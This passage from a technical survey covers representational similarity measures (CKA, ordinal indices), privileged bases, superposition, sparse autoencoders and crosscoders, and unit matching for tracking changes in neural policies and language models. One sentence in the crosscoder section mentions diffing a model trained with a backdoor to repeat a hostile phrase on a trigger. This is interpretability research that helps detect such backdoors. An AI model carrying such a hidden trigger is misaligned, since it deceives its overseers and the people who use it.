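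A low score doesn't mean that behaviour has changed either, as the tripled unit shows. According to Klabunde and colleagues, networks with similar outputs can have very different activations, but if their outputs differ, their activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference.

These measures are unsuitable for comparing a policy's outputs, because each output controls a particular motor. If a later policy swapped the motor commands for the left and right legs, CKA between the old and new commands would be 1, even though the robot would probably fall.

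### Tables of states, neighbours and order

A researcher can also keep the table of similarities between states, called the state-similarity matrix, instead of reducing it to one number. This matrix is the basis of representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte's group introduced. Its entries are often cosines between the layer's responses to two states. Rotating or uniformly scaling the activations does not change these cosines. From the table, the researcher can check whether the layer responds similarly to a particular pair of states, such as two moments in the stride with opposite legs forward.

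Neighbour measures use only the closest states. For each state i, let N_X(i) be the k states whose activations are nearest to its own at one checkpoint, and N_Y(i) the k nearest at the other. The overlap is

(1 / Tk) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)|,

which is the average share of neighbours that the checkpoints have in common. With 1,000 states and k = 10, chance alone would give about 0.01. On a robot's rollout, though, a state's nearest neighbours are usually the moments just before and after it. Two quite different networks could then have a high overlap, which is another reason to thin the frames.

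Ordinal measures use all the distances but keep only their order. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) defines two. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of triples for which state A is closer to B than to C in both networks or in neither. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) applies the same test to separate pairs, comparing the distance between A and B with the distance between C and D. Both indices are invariant to any change that keeps the order of the distances. With Euclidean distance, this includes rotation, uniform scaling and shifts of the whole set of activations.

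A small example by Soares and colleagues shows how TSI and QSI differ. Four points lie on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, with D very large, and the last one moves to D + 1. From each point, the order of the others by distance is unchanged, so TSI stays at 1. But the gap between the last two points, which was larger than the gap between the first two, now equals it, and QSI falls to 1/3. If the last point had moved only to D + 1.1, no order would have changed and QSI would have stayed at 1. An ordinal score can therefore jump after a tiny movement or stay the same after a large one, although with many states such jumps mostly average out.

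In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank such measures by strength. Two networks with all the same distances must also have the same order of distances, and networks with the same order must have the same neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse. They use this ranking to explain why recent studies disagree about whether large models are becoming more alike. Some of those studies compared neighbours and others compared distances.

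The overlap also depends on the size of the reference set. If k stays at 10 while the number of states grows, each state's ten nearest neighbours get closer to it, so the overlap measures finer structure and can fall for the same two networks. Keeping k proportional to the number of states avoids much of this.

### A few states can decide the score

CKA weights by variance, so it is also sensitive to a few extreme states. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that it is often easy to change a CKA score without substantially changing what the network does. Murphy and colleagues, summarising that work, note that moving part of the data is one way to do this.

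The effect can be strong. Suppose 1,000 states vary equally in 50 uncorrelated directions, and 20 randomly chosen states all shift the same way while the other 98% stay where they are. If the 20 states shift by the typical distance between two states, CKA with the original layer is about 0.93. At five times that distance it is 0.14, and at ten times it is 0.04.

Such a shift need not affect behaviour. In the walking robot's controller, the second hidden layer has 150 units but feeds only 8 motor commands, so at least 142 dimensions of its activation space have no influence on the commands. The activations for a group of states can shift along those dimensions without changing any action, as long as none would have to fall below zero.

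Soares and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026. They took 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and 10,000 activations from an image classifier, then moved 2% of the points in each set away in random directions by increasing amounts. CKA eventually fell almost to zero on both datasets. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA fell less, but still noticeably. Neighbour overlap also collapsed. The researchers attribute this to defining closeness by dot products, which can make a single extreme point count as a near neighbour of many others.

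TSI stayed at about 0.94 on the random points. This is close to its minimum possible value, because the 94% of triples (0.98³) with no displaced point keep their order. The corresponding minimum for QSI is 0.98⁴, or 92%. The ordinal measures have a chance level of about 0.5 for unrelated networks, regardless of the number of states or units, whereas the chance level of plain CKA depends on both. Estimating the ordinal measures also takes little compute, since about 18,400 randomly chosen triples give TSI to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the number of states.

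Whether this robustness helps depends on what the unusual states are. If 20 of a robot's 1,000 reference states show it stumbling, a policy that completely reorganised only its response to stumbling would still have a TSI of at least 0.94. CKA might fall sharply or hardly at all, depending on how large the activations in those 20 states are. A separate score for the stumbling states would be more informative than either TSI or CKA.

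CKA can also stay high when most of the fine structure has gone. Soares and colleagues describe two distant clusters of points and shuffle some of the points within one. CKA approaches 1 as the gap between the clusters grows, because that gap accounts for nearly all the variance. The same could happen if a layer places walking and hopping states far apart. Even TSI changes only moderately. If one of two equal clusters is completely scrambled, a rough count of the affected triples gives a TSI of about 0.88.

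### No measure wins every test

CKA scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version of CKA. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) compared the code from five research projects and found 12 distinct versions. They differ in how they measure similarity between states, how they correct for sampling, and whether they report the cosine or the corresponding angle. On one pair of datasets the versions gave widely different scores, and no simple conversion makes them all agree.

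The broadest comparison between measures is a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*. It applies 24 measures to 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Since nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, the researchers built six tests in which they had good reason to expect a particular answer:

- Networks that differ more in accuracy should have lower similarity scores.
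- So should networks that differ more in their individual predictions.
- Networks trained on equally randomised labels should resemble one another more than networks trained on labels randomised to a different degree.
- The same should hold for networks that rely to the same degree on an artificial shortcut in the data.
- It should also hold for networks trained with the same amount of image or text alteration.
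- Within one network, neighbouring layers should be more alike than distant ones.

No measure ranked first in all three domains. Across the six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. Neighbour-based measures ranked first for image models and graph networks. Procrustes distance never ranked first, but it was in the top half in all three domains.

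The results could differ sharply even on one test. Projection-weighted CCA ordered the layers of one graph network and one language model perfectly, with correlations of 1.00 between similarity and layer distance, but the correlation was only 0.11 on an image network. In the randomised-labels test on a language model, Procrustes distance scored 0.86 without normalisation but only 0.49 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation.

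The benchmark contains no reinforcement-learning policies and almost always uses the last hidden layer. Most of its tests compare separately trained networks, while someone following a robot's training compares checkpoints of a single run. The benchmark therefore can't show which measure is best for a policy, but it gives a reason to report at least two measures that weight the activations differently, such as CKA and Procrustes distance.

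### Which layers change with the task

Layer-level scores have been most useful for showing where in a network change is concentrated. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on five classes and then on five others, and used CKA to compare each layer before and after the second round of training. In three types of network, the layers near the input stayed much the same while those near the output changed substantially.

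A late layer's activations depend on every layer before it, so a low CKA there could result from changes to earlier layers' weights. The researchers therefore ran two further experiments. When they held the weights of the earliest layers fixed during the second task, the network learned that task almost as well, so changing those weights was largely unnecessary. Resetting the last layers to their weights from the end of the first task raised accuracy on that task considerably, and far more than resetting the same number of early layers.

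Ramasesh and colleagues also tested two remedies for forgetting, replay and elastic weight consolidation. The latter penalises moving weights away from their earlier values. Both remedies reduced the change in the later layers. But stable later layers aren't essential for remembering, since the paper gives an example of another method that preserves the old task while those layers change freely.

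The robot-arm model in the previous section fits this pattern, since its action stage changed more than its vision stage. A walking robot may not follow it, because its 48 observations need no visual processing and its tasks differ only in what they reward.

### Language models after reinforcement learning

A language model trained with reinforcement learning is also a neural policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) followed three models of about 8 billion parameters through mid-training, which continued ordinary training on selected text (much of it mathematics, code and science), and then through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. They gave each checkpoint the same 200 texts from each of three sources, averaged every layer's activations over the tokens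 of each text, and computed linear CKA.

Mid-training changed some layers a great deal. On maths questions, CKA fell to about 0.63 in the last layer of one model and 0.41 in a late layer of another. Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing by this measure. CKA stayed above 0.998 for every model and source, and the lowest value in the detailed results was 0.9993.

Reinforcement learning nonetheless changed the models' behaviour. On 200 held-out maths problems, the success rate rose from 43.1% to 64.6% for LLaMA-3.1, from 61.6% to 83.0% for Nemotron-H, and from 75.5% to 79.5% for Granite-3.3. In the two models whose weights the researchers examined, about 5% of the weights had changed by more than 1%.

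The way change is measured helps explain how both results can be true. Averaging over tokens can hide a change that affects only a few of them, or one that raises an activation at some tokens and lowers it at others. If a few directions hold most of the variance, CKA can also stay at 0.999 while many low-variance directions change, as in the invented layer with eleven directions.

The models were also processing fixed texts rather than generating their own answers. After reinforcement learning, LLaMA's typical answer to a maths problem ran to 1,188 tokens. In an answer that long, a slight change in the activations can switch the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

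Small samples may also have raised the scores. The reported minimums come from repeated samples of 100 texts. At that sample size, unrelated random data would give a plain CKA of about 0.98 for a layer of 4,096 units, the width of LLaMA-3.1's layers. The very small variation between samples doesn't rule this out, because the bias affects every sample alike. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the same procedure gave scores as low as 0.41 for mid-training.

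The PRISM result is good evidence that reinforcement learning left the main arrangement of these texts intact. It doesn't show that individual units kept their responses, and the maths results show directly that behaviour changed.

### Two algorithms in one maze

The maze study by Halvagal and colleagues shows what a researcher can learn from a full state-similarity matrix. The maze has six successive choices between two paths, and the DQN and PPO networks take an overhead image of it as input. Both networks have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers.

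The researchers recorded each layer's response to every state, centred the responses, and computed the cosine between them for every pair of states. They then averaged the cosines separately for pairs of equivalent states and pairs of same-action states. Equivalent states occupy matching positions in the maze, so swapping them and the corresponding moves leaves the problem unchanged. Same-action states share the same best move, such as "up".

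The DQN network grouped equivalent states, and the PPO network grouped states that require the same action. This fits what each algorithm learns, because equivalent states lead to the same future reward even when they require different actions.

The researchers counted how many pairs were both equivalent and same-action, because the contrast would mean little if the two groups contained mostly the same pairs. Of all pairs, 2.4% are equivalent and 30% share the best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also share the best action, which explains a slight similarity between same-action states in the DQN network. But only 5% of the same-action pairs are equivalent, so equivalence can't account for the PPO result.

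DQN and PPO also learn from different experience. DQN uses stored experience, including the actions of earlier versions of the policy, while PPO is "on-policy", meaning that it learns only from what the current policy does. The study's third algorithm, SARSA(n), separates the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, because it is on-policy like PPO but estimates future reward like DQN. The researchers trained it on a smaller maze with four choices and random starting positions, and retrained DQN and PPO there for comparison. SARSA(n) still grouped the states as DQN did.

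One weakness of the control is that the researchers helped SARSA(n) learn by adding a reward based on the distance to the goal. Equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so this reward may itself have made the network more likely to treat them alike.

The pattern was weaker outside the maze. In a pole-balancing task, both DQN and PPO gave similar responses to states that called for the same action, but only DQN gave similar responses to mirror-image states. In the video game Pong, DQN showed only a slight tendency to respond similarly to mirror-image states.

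A CKA score between the DQN and PPO networks could have shown that they differed, but not that one grouped states by position and the other by action. The researchers were able to find these groupings because they already knew which pairs of states to compare.

### The same score from different changes

Even a full state-similarity matrix describes the layer's combined response and doesn't show which units produced it. Suppose a layer has 150 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and its CKA between two checkpoints is 0.90. Fifteen units may have taken on entirely new responses while the other 135 stayed the same, or all 150 may have changed a little, each still correlating at 0.95 with its own earlier trace. CKA alone can't distinguish the layer with 135 unchanged units from the layer with none.

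## Which directions in a layer count as its parts

A researcher has to track a layer's individual parts to tell whether 15 of its 150 units have changed completely or all 150 have changed a little. The units are the obvious parts, and each one is an axis of the layer's 150-dimensional activation space, but any other 150 independent directions in that space would describe the activations just as completely. A basis is the set of directions that a researcher treats as the parts.

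We have more reason to treat a basis as the right one if the network's computation depends on it. One way to test this is to transform a layer's activations, adjust the weights to compensate, and see whether the policy stays the same.

### Reordering, scaling and rotation

Let a layer again compute h = ReLU(W₁s + b₁), and let the next layer receive W₂h + b₂. As described earlier, reordering or rescaling the units can leave the policy unchanged. This works because ReLU acts on each unit separately. For a permutation matrix P, which reorders the units:

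ReLU(PW₁s + Pb₁) = Ph

(W₂Pᵀ)(Ph) + b₂ = W₂h + b₂

For a diagonal matrix D of positive numbers, which scales each unit:

ReLU(DW₁s + Db₁) = Dh

(W₂D⁻¹)(Dh) + b₂ = W₂h + b₂

A rotation Q mixes the units, so in general it does not give the same result before ReLU as after it:

ReLU(QW₁s + Qb₁) ≠ Qh

(W₂Qᵀ) ReLU(QW₁s + Qb₁) + b₂ ≠ W₂h + b₂

For example, suppose two units receive inputs of 1 and −1, so their activations are (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first would give (0, −1.41), so the activations would be (0, 0), and no outgoing weights could recover the 1.

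In a purely linear layer, where h = W₁s + b₁, the next layer can undo the rotation:

QW₁s + Qb₁ = Qh

(W₂Qᵀ)(Qh) + b₂ = W₂h + b₂

Any invertible matrix would work in place of Q, with its inverse in place of Qᵀ. The walking robot's controller has no linear hidden layer, but transformers, the networks behind most language models, have something close to one in the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output.

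A ReLU layer can also behave linearly on a particular set of states. If a unit's input is above zero for every reference state, the unit passes it on unchanged. Training could rotate a group of such units without changing the policy's actions on those states, provided the biases adjust to keep every input above zero.

### Two units rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose two units have the centred traces (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) over four reference states. At a later checkpoint, a 45-degree rotation has replaced them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2:

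(1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1.41, 1.41)

The best one-to-one match pairs each unit with its own later version, and both pairs have a cosine of 0.71. Linear CKA is exactly 1.

A researcher tracking individual units would conclude that both had changed a lot, because each old trace accounts for only half the variance of its match (0.71² = 0.5) and the first unit now responds to two of the four states instead of all four. CKA would show no change, because the distances between states are the same as before. Both measurements are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the unit axes have a special role in the network.

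### The case for units

A basis is privileged if the network's architecture or training favours it over its rotations. The algebra above gives one reason to think that units form a privileged basis, since ReLU acts only along their axes.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also favour some axes. Plain gradient descent takes the same step whichever way the axes point. Adam, another common optimiser, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. If two weights have steady gradients of 0.1 and 1, Adam moves both by about the same amount. If the axes were rotated so that one pointed along the gradient, Adam would move only along that axis. The path Adam takes therefore depends on the axes, even in a linear layer.

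There is also evidence from trained networks. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that many different sets of unit responses can produce the same arrangement of states. To tell such sets apart, they use a stricter version of Procrustes distance that allows only reordering:

d(X, Y) = min over permutations P of ‖X − YP‖_F

Every reordering is an orthogonal transformation, so the permutation distance can't be smaller than the Procrustes distance. In the 45-degree example, with both matrices scaled to a norm of 1, the Procrustes distance is 0 and the permutation distance is 0.77. A large gap between the two suggests that a layer has rotated. If both distances are large and close to each other, that suggests a change that no rotation can explain.

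Khosla and Williams also extended the stricter distance to layers of different widths. They found that the responses of individual units agree above chance in deep layers of both artificial and biological networks, which wouldn't happen if training chose the axes at random. The near-perfect correlations that Li's group found between some first-layer units of separately trained networks also suggest that the axes aren't random. However, agreement above chance doesn't show that every unit is a meaningful part.

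### The case against units

The main objection is that one unit may respond to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input that the layer represents. Such a unit is called polysemantic. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are not at right angles. If so, most features are combinations of several neurons.

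A linear layer of two units can hold three features this way, along directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only B is active, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A later unit can read each feature by taking the dot product with its direction. This gives 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C, and ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so all three readings are exact. When A and B are both active, the same method gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

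The first unit responds to all three features. If A disappeared during later training, the unit's trace would change even though B and C had persisted. It is unclear how much this matters for a walking robot. Its joint angles and speeds vary constantly, so they are not sparse, but occasional events such as a stumble might be.

In language models, units can change while the information they carry stays readable. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed the 5% of neurons that responded most to each of 169 elements of the Python language. All 169 sets were still changing at the last pretraining checkpoint, but a linear probe identified the elements with a median accuracy of at least 0.998 at each of the three checkpoints tested.

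### Whether outputs determine the basis

If two policies behave identically, one might hope that their hidden activations must match as well. Identifiability theory studies how far outputs determine what is inside a model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, apply it to models that give each possible output y a probability

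p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Here f(x) is the last hidden layer's response to input x, with M entries, and g(y) is the vector of output weights for y. Many classifiers and language models have this form, as do policies that choose among separate actions.

Choose one output y₀ for comparison. The formula gives

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

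If two models give equal probabilities everywhere, these dot products must be equal too. M independent differences g(y) − g(y₀) then give M linear equations that determine f(x) in one model from f′(x) in the other. The solution is f(x) = A f′(x) for some matrix A, which is invertible if the responses also vary in all M dimensions.

This result holds only when there are more outputs than hidden units. GPT-2, an early language model, easily meets this condition with about 50,000 output tokens, but a policy that chooses among eight actions from a layer of 150 units does not. Even when the condition is met, A may rotate and stretch the activations, so identical outputs don't determine which directions are the layer's parts.

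Nearly identical outputs guarantee much less. Nielsen and colleagues measured the gap between outputs with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal. They built pairs of models whose hidden responses form one cluster per label, with the clusters in a different order in each model. Increasing the length of the output weight vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the hidden layers never rose above 0.001. The longer vectors push the probability of the top label towards 1, so differences in how the models order the unlikely labels hardly affect the KL divergence.

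Ordinary training produced a similar result in two image classifiers with two-dimensional final layers. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without having nearly equal outputs.

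A different measure of output distance, which compares log-probabilities and so also counts unlikely labels, does limit how much the hidden layers can differ. If this distance is at most ε, the representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of hidden units and 1 is the practical maximum difference. For 150 units, this limit is informative only when ε is below 1/300. On artificial data, wider networks produced closer outputs by this measure and more similar representations. The theory covers only the final hidden layer and its output weights, and extending it to earlier layers remains an open problem.

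### Following learned features

A researcher can learn a set of directions from the activations instead of using the layer's units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set called a dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder stores one direction per feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total feature activation. The dictionary can have many more features than the layer has units, so it can describe superposition.

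Sparsity also helps to choose the directions in the 45-degree rotation example. At the earlier checkpoint, the first state has activations (1, 1). Describing it along the unit axes takes a total activation of 2, but a single feature along the diagonal takes only 1.41. At the later checkpoint, the same state has activations (1.41, 0), which a single feature along the first axis can describe with the same total of 1.41. A sparse dictionary would therefore have the same four features at both checkpoints, each active in one state, but their directions would move from between the unit axes to along them. With only four states, this amounts to memorising them, so a real dictionary needs far more data.

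Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint would leave the researcher with another matching problem. A crosscoder, which Lindsey's group introduced, avoids this by training one dictionary on several checkpoints at once. If a_c(x) is the activation vector at checkpoint c for input x, the crosscoder computes:

f(x) = ReLU(Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b)

â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b_c

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_c and decoder matrix D_c, but all share the feature activations f. The loss is

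Σ_c ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) Σ_c ‖d_i,c‖,

where d_i,c is feature i's direction at checkpoint c and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If feature i does nothing to reconstruct checkpoint c, the penalty pushes the norm ‖d_i,c‖ to zero. A rising norm thus suggests that a feature is appearing, and a falling one that it is fading. The angle between two of its decoder directions shows how far the feature has rotated.

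Computing a feature's norm at each checkpoint and then adding the norms makes it easier to find features exclusive to one checkpoint. A feature with norm 1 at both checkpoints has a total of 2, compared with 1 for an exclusive feature. Combining both directions into one long vector would give a norm of √2, or about 1.41, so the second checkpoint would add only 0.41 to the penalty.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which applies the method to language models' output weights, interprets the shape of a decoder norm curve over training but not its height, because doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoders changes nothing. In crosscoders trained across layers, *fmxcoders* found norms spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers, on average, drove each feature's activation. Likewise, a large norm at some checkpoint may show that a feature helps to reconstruct that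 checkpoint's activations without showing that they drive the feature.

### False exclusive features

The same penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one checkpoint when both have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak but real contribution. Suppose a feature is either off or active at 1, and its contribution to a checkpoint's activations has length c. The decoder norm d that minimises (c − d)² + λd is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 at the later checkpoint gives a norm of 0.8, while one of 0.15 at the earlier checkpoint gives 0, so the feature looks new at the later checkpoint even though it was already present at the earlier one.

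In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared concept with a different feature at each checkpoint. A shared feature with activation 1 and a norm of 1 at each checkpoint adds 2λ to the loss. Two exclusive features, one per checkpoint, also add 2λ and reconstruct the activations equally well, so using the shared feature does not lower the loss.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by finding the multiple of a supposedly exclusive feature's direction that best fits the other model's activations. They divided this by the corresponding multiple for the feature's own model, which gives a ratio near 0 for a truly exclusive feature and near 1 for an equally shared one. They computed separate ratios for the reconstruction and the leftover error to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. When they compared the base and chat versions of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, most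 of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed the test.

They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on small norms, and two features for one concept take up two of the limited places. With this rule, most of the apparently exclusive features passed.

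Another problem is that exclusive features tend to respond to many unrelated inputs. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so when the dictionary is too small, an exclusive feature must cover more inputs to be equally useful. In artificial data, the difference appeared with 700 true features and 1,024 dictionary slots, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 slots.

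Their remedy is to reserve some features as shared, give them the same decoder in both models, and reduce their sparsity penalty to 10% to 20% of the usual level. These features absorb much of what the models have in common. The researchers tested this on a model trained to repeat a hostile phrase when it saw a trigger. Most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the trained behaviour.

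### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Learned features also depend on the random seed that sets a dictionary's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same feature in another dictionary with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B.

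As dictionaries get larger, a smaller share of their features tends to recur across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share with a match in a dictionary from another seed fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. Dictionaries with similar average scores can also recover different features. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) tested whether dictionaries from three seeds recovered each of 384 features. Average scores differed by at most 0.0054, but 55% of the features were recovered by only one or two of the three dictionaries.

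One apparent exception is *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), in which 84% of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between two runs. Nearly every feature also had the same index in both dictionaries. With independent random starting weights, indices would match only by chance, so the two runs probably started from the same dictionary.

The disagreement is partly the rotation problem again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. Most features were either stable, reappearing in nearly every dictionary, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their being active less often. Although the unstable features'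 individual directions did not recur, together they spanned much the same subspace in each run, so different seeds had found different bases for it.

Separate dictionaries for two checkpoints could therefore differ greatly even if the policy had not changed. Training two dictionaries with different seeds on the same checkpoint gives a baseline for how much they differ because of the seed alone. A crosscoder removes the need to match dictionaries across checkpoints, but its features can still depend on its seed, so it is worth training more than one.

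### What happens to features during training

Crosscoders have found features that last a long time during pretraining while their directions change. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and then persisted, typically with a norm above the researchers' threshold at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because 20 of the 32 checkpoints came from the first 7% of training, 60% of the checkpoints does not correspond to 60% of training.

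For most features, the direction after step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to the direction before it, and then rotated slowly. A feature can therefore respond to the same inputs throughout while the units that represent it change. This helps reconcile lasting features with the changing sets of neurons in Wilam's study.

Some features become important only after performance has stopped improving. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on groups of two or three checkpoints from three language models. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for a grammatically correct word. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by its total across the compared checkpoints.

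In Pythia 1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement passed 90% by 4 billion tokens of training and held steady after that. A feature for the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points. In general, features for grammatical categories replaced detectors of particular word fragments.

These shares use the size of each effect but not its sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can look equally important at both. The shrinkage problem can also distort them, because if the penalty has wrongly reduced a feature's decoder to zero at a checkpoint, setting the feature to zero has no effect there.

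Fine-tuning seems to leave most features in place. Lindsey's group used a crosscoder with a million features to compare the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Only four to five thousand features were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the shared ones pointed in similar directions in both. This crosscoder used the original penalty, so some of the features that appeared exclusive may actually be shared.

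Minder's group tested whether exclusive features affect behaviour by adding some of the chat model's features to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model from there. Adding the top half of the 3,176 features that BatchTopK ranked as most exclusive closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own outputs over nine early response tokens, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. Over full responses, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the whole dictionary did. The two crosscoders differed in similar ways on models tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

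A crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs, because it uses the same feature activations for every checkpoint. If a robot's ground-contact feature responded only during walking at first and later also during hopping, the crosscoder might show one feature fading and another appearing.

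## Matching units between checkpoints and between training runs

To follow individual units, a researcher must decide which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in another. For two layers of 150 units, this starts with a table of 22,500 similarities, where entry Sᵢⱼ is the cosine between the standardised traces of unit i in the first layer and unit j in the second. Matching selects 150 pairs from this table.

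### The assignment problem

The usual rule is to choose the one-to-one pairing with the largest total similarity. If σ(i) is the partner of unit i, the task is to find

max over pairings σ of Σᵢ S(i, σ(i)),

where no two units share a partner. This is the linear assignment problem.

Matching the most similar pair of units first, and then the most similar pair that remains, can give a lower total similarity than another matching. Suppose unit 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two units of another layer, and unit 2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Starting with the 0.9 pair leaves only the 0.1 pair, for a total of 1.0. The other matching gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

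The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the largest total without trying every pairing. It gives each row i a number aᵢ and each column j a number bⱼ, such that aᵢ + bⱼ is never less than Sᵢⱼ. A pairing uses every row and column once, so its total can't exceed the sum of all these numbers. The algorithm adjusts the numbers and the pairing until the pairing's total equals that sum, which proves that no other pairing has a larger total. In the example, row numbers of 0.8 and 0.7 and column numbers of 0.1 and 0 add up to 1.6.

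Standard versions need at most a number of steps proportional to N³ for N units. For the walking robot's layers, that is a few million steps, which a computer finishes in well under a second. A layer of 4,096 units needs about 20,000 times as many.

The guarantee covers only the total, so a unit may lose its most similar partner, as unit 1 does above. The algorithm also returns a best pairing for two layers that have nothing in common. For two unrelated layers of 150 independent units, a unit's best partner still correlates with it at about 0.08 over 1,000 independent states, and at about 0.26 if the states carry only as much information as 105 independent ones. Choosing the partners on one set of states and scoring them on another removes this inflation.

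The table can also hold other kinds of similarity. Li and colleagues repeated their matching of image classifiers using mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations, and seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) builds the table from the regions of input space in which each neuron is active.

### Four units that exchange roles

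Suppose a layer of four units has these centred traces over four reference states:

u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)

u₂ = (2, 1, −1, −2)

u₃ = (1, −1, 1, −1)

u₄ = (1, −1, −1, 1)

By the next checkpoint, units 1 and 2 have exchanged traces, and so have units 3 and 4. The cosines between the checkpoints are:

| Earlier unit | Later unit 1 | Later unit 2 | Later unit 3 | Later unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
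| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing each unit with the later unit of the same index gives scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.47. The Hungarian algorithm matches earlier units 1, 2, 3 and 4 with later units 2, 1, 4 and 3, and every pair scores 1.

If the two layers came from separately initialised runs, only the matched scores would be meaningful, because the order of the units would be arbitrary. Between successive checkpoints of one run, index scores are meaningful too, because each unit developed from the earlier unit with the same index. Unit 3's index score of 0 shows that training completely changed its response. The matched score of 1 shows that the layer still contains the old response, but in a different unit.

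Matching can hide an exchange that affects behaviour. The policy stays the same only if units 3 and 4 also exchanged their outgoing weights. Otherwise, the next layer receives each signal through the wrong connection and the robot may move differently, but the matched scores are still 1. Index scores can also understate an exchange. Units 1 and 2 exchanged roles just as completely as units 3 and 4, but their index scores fell only to 0.95 because their traces were so alike.

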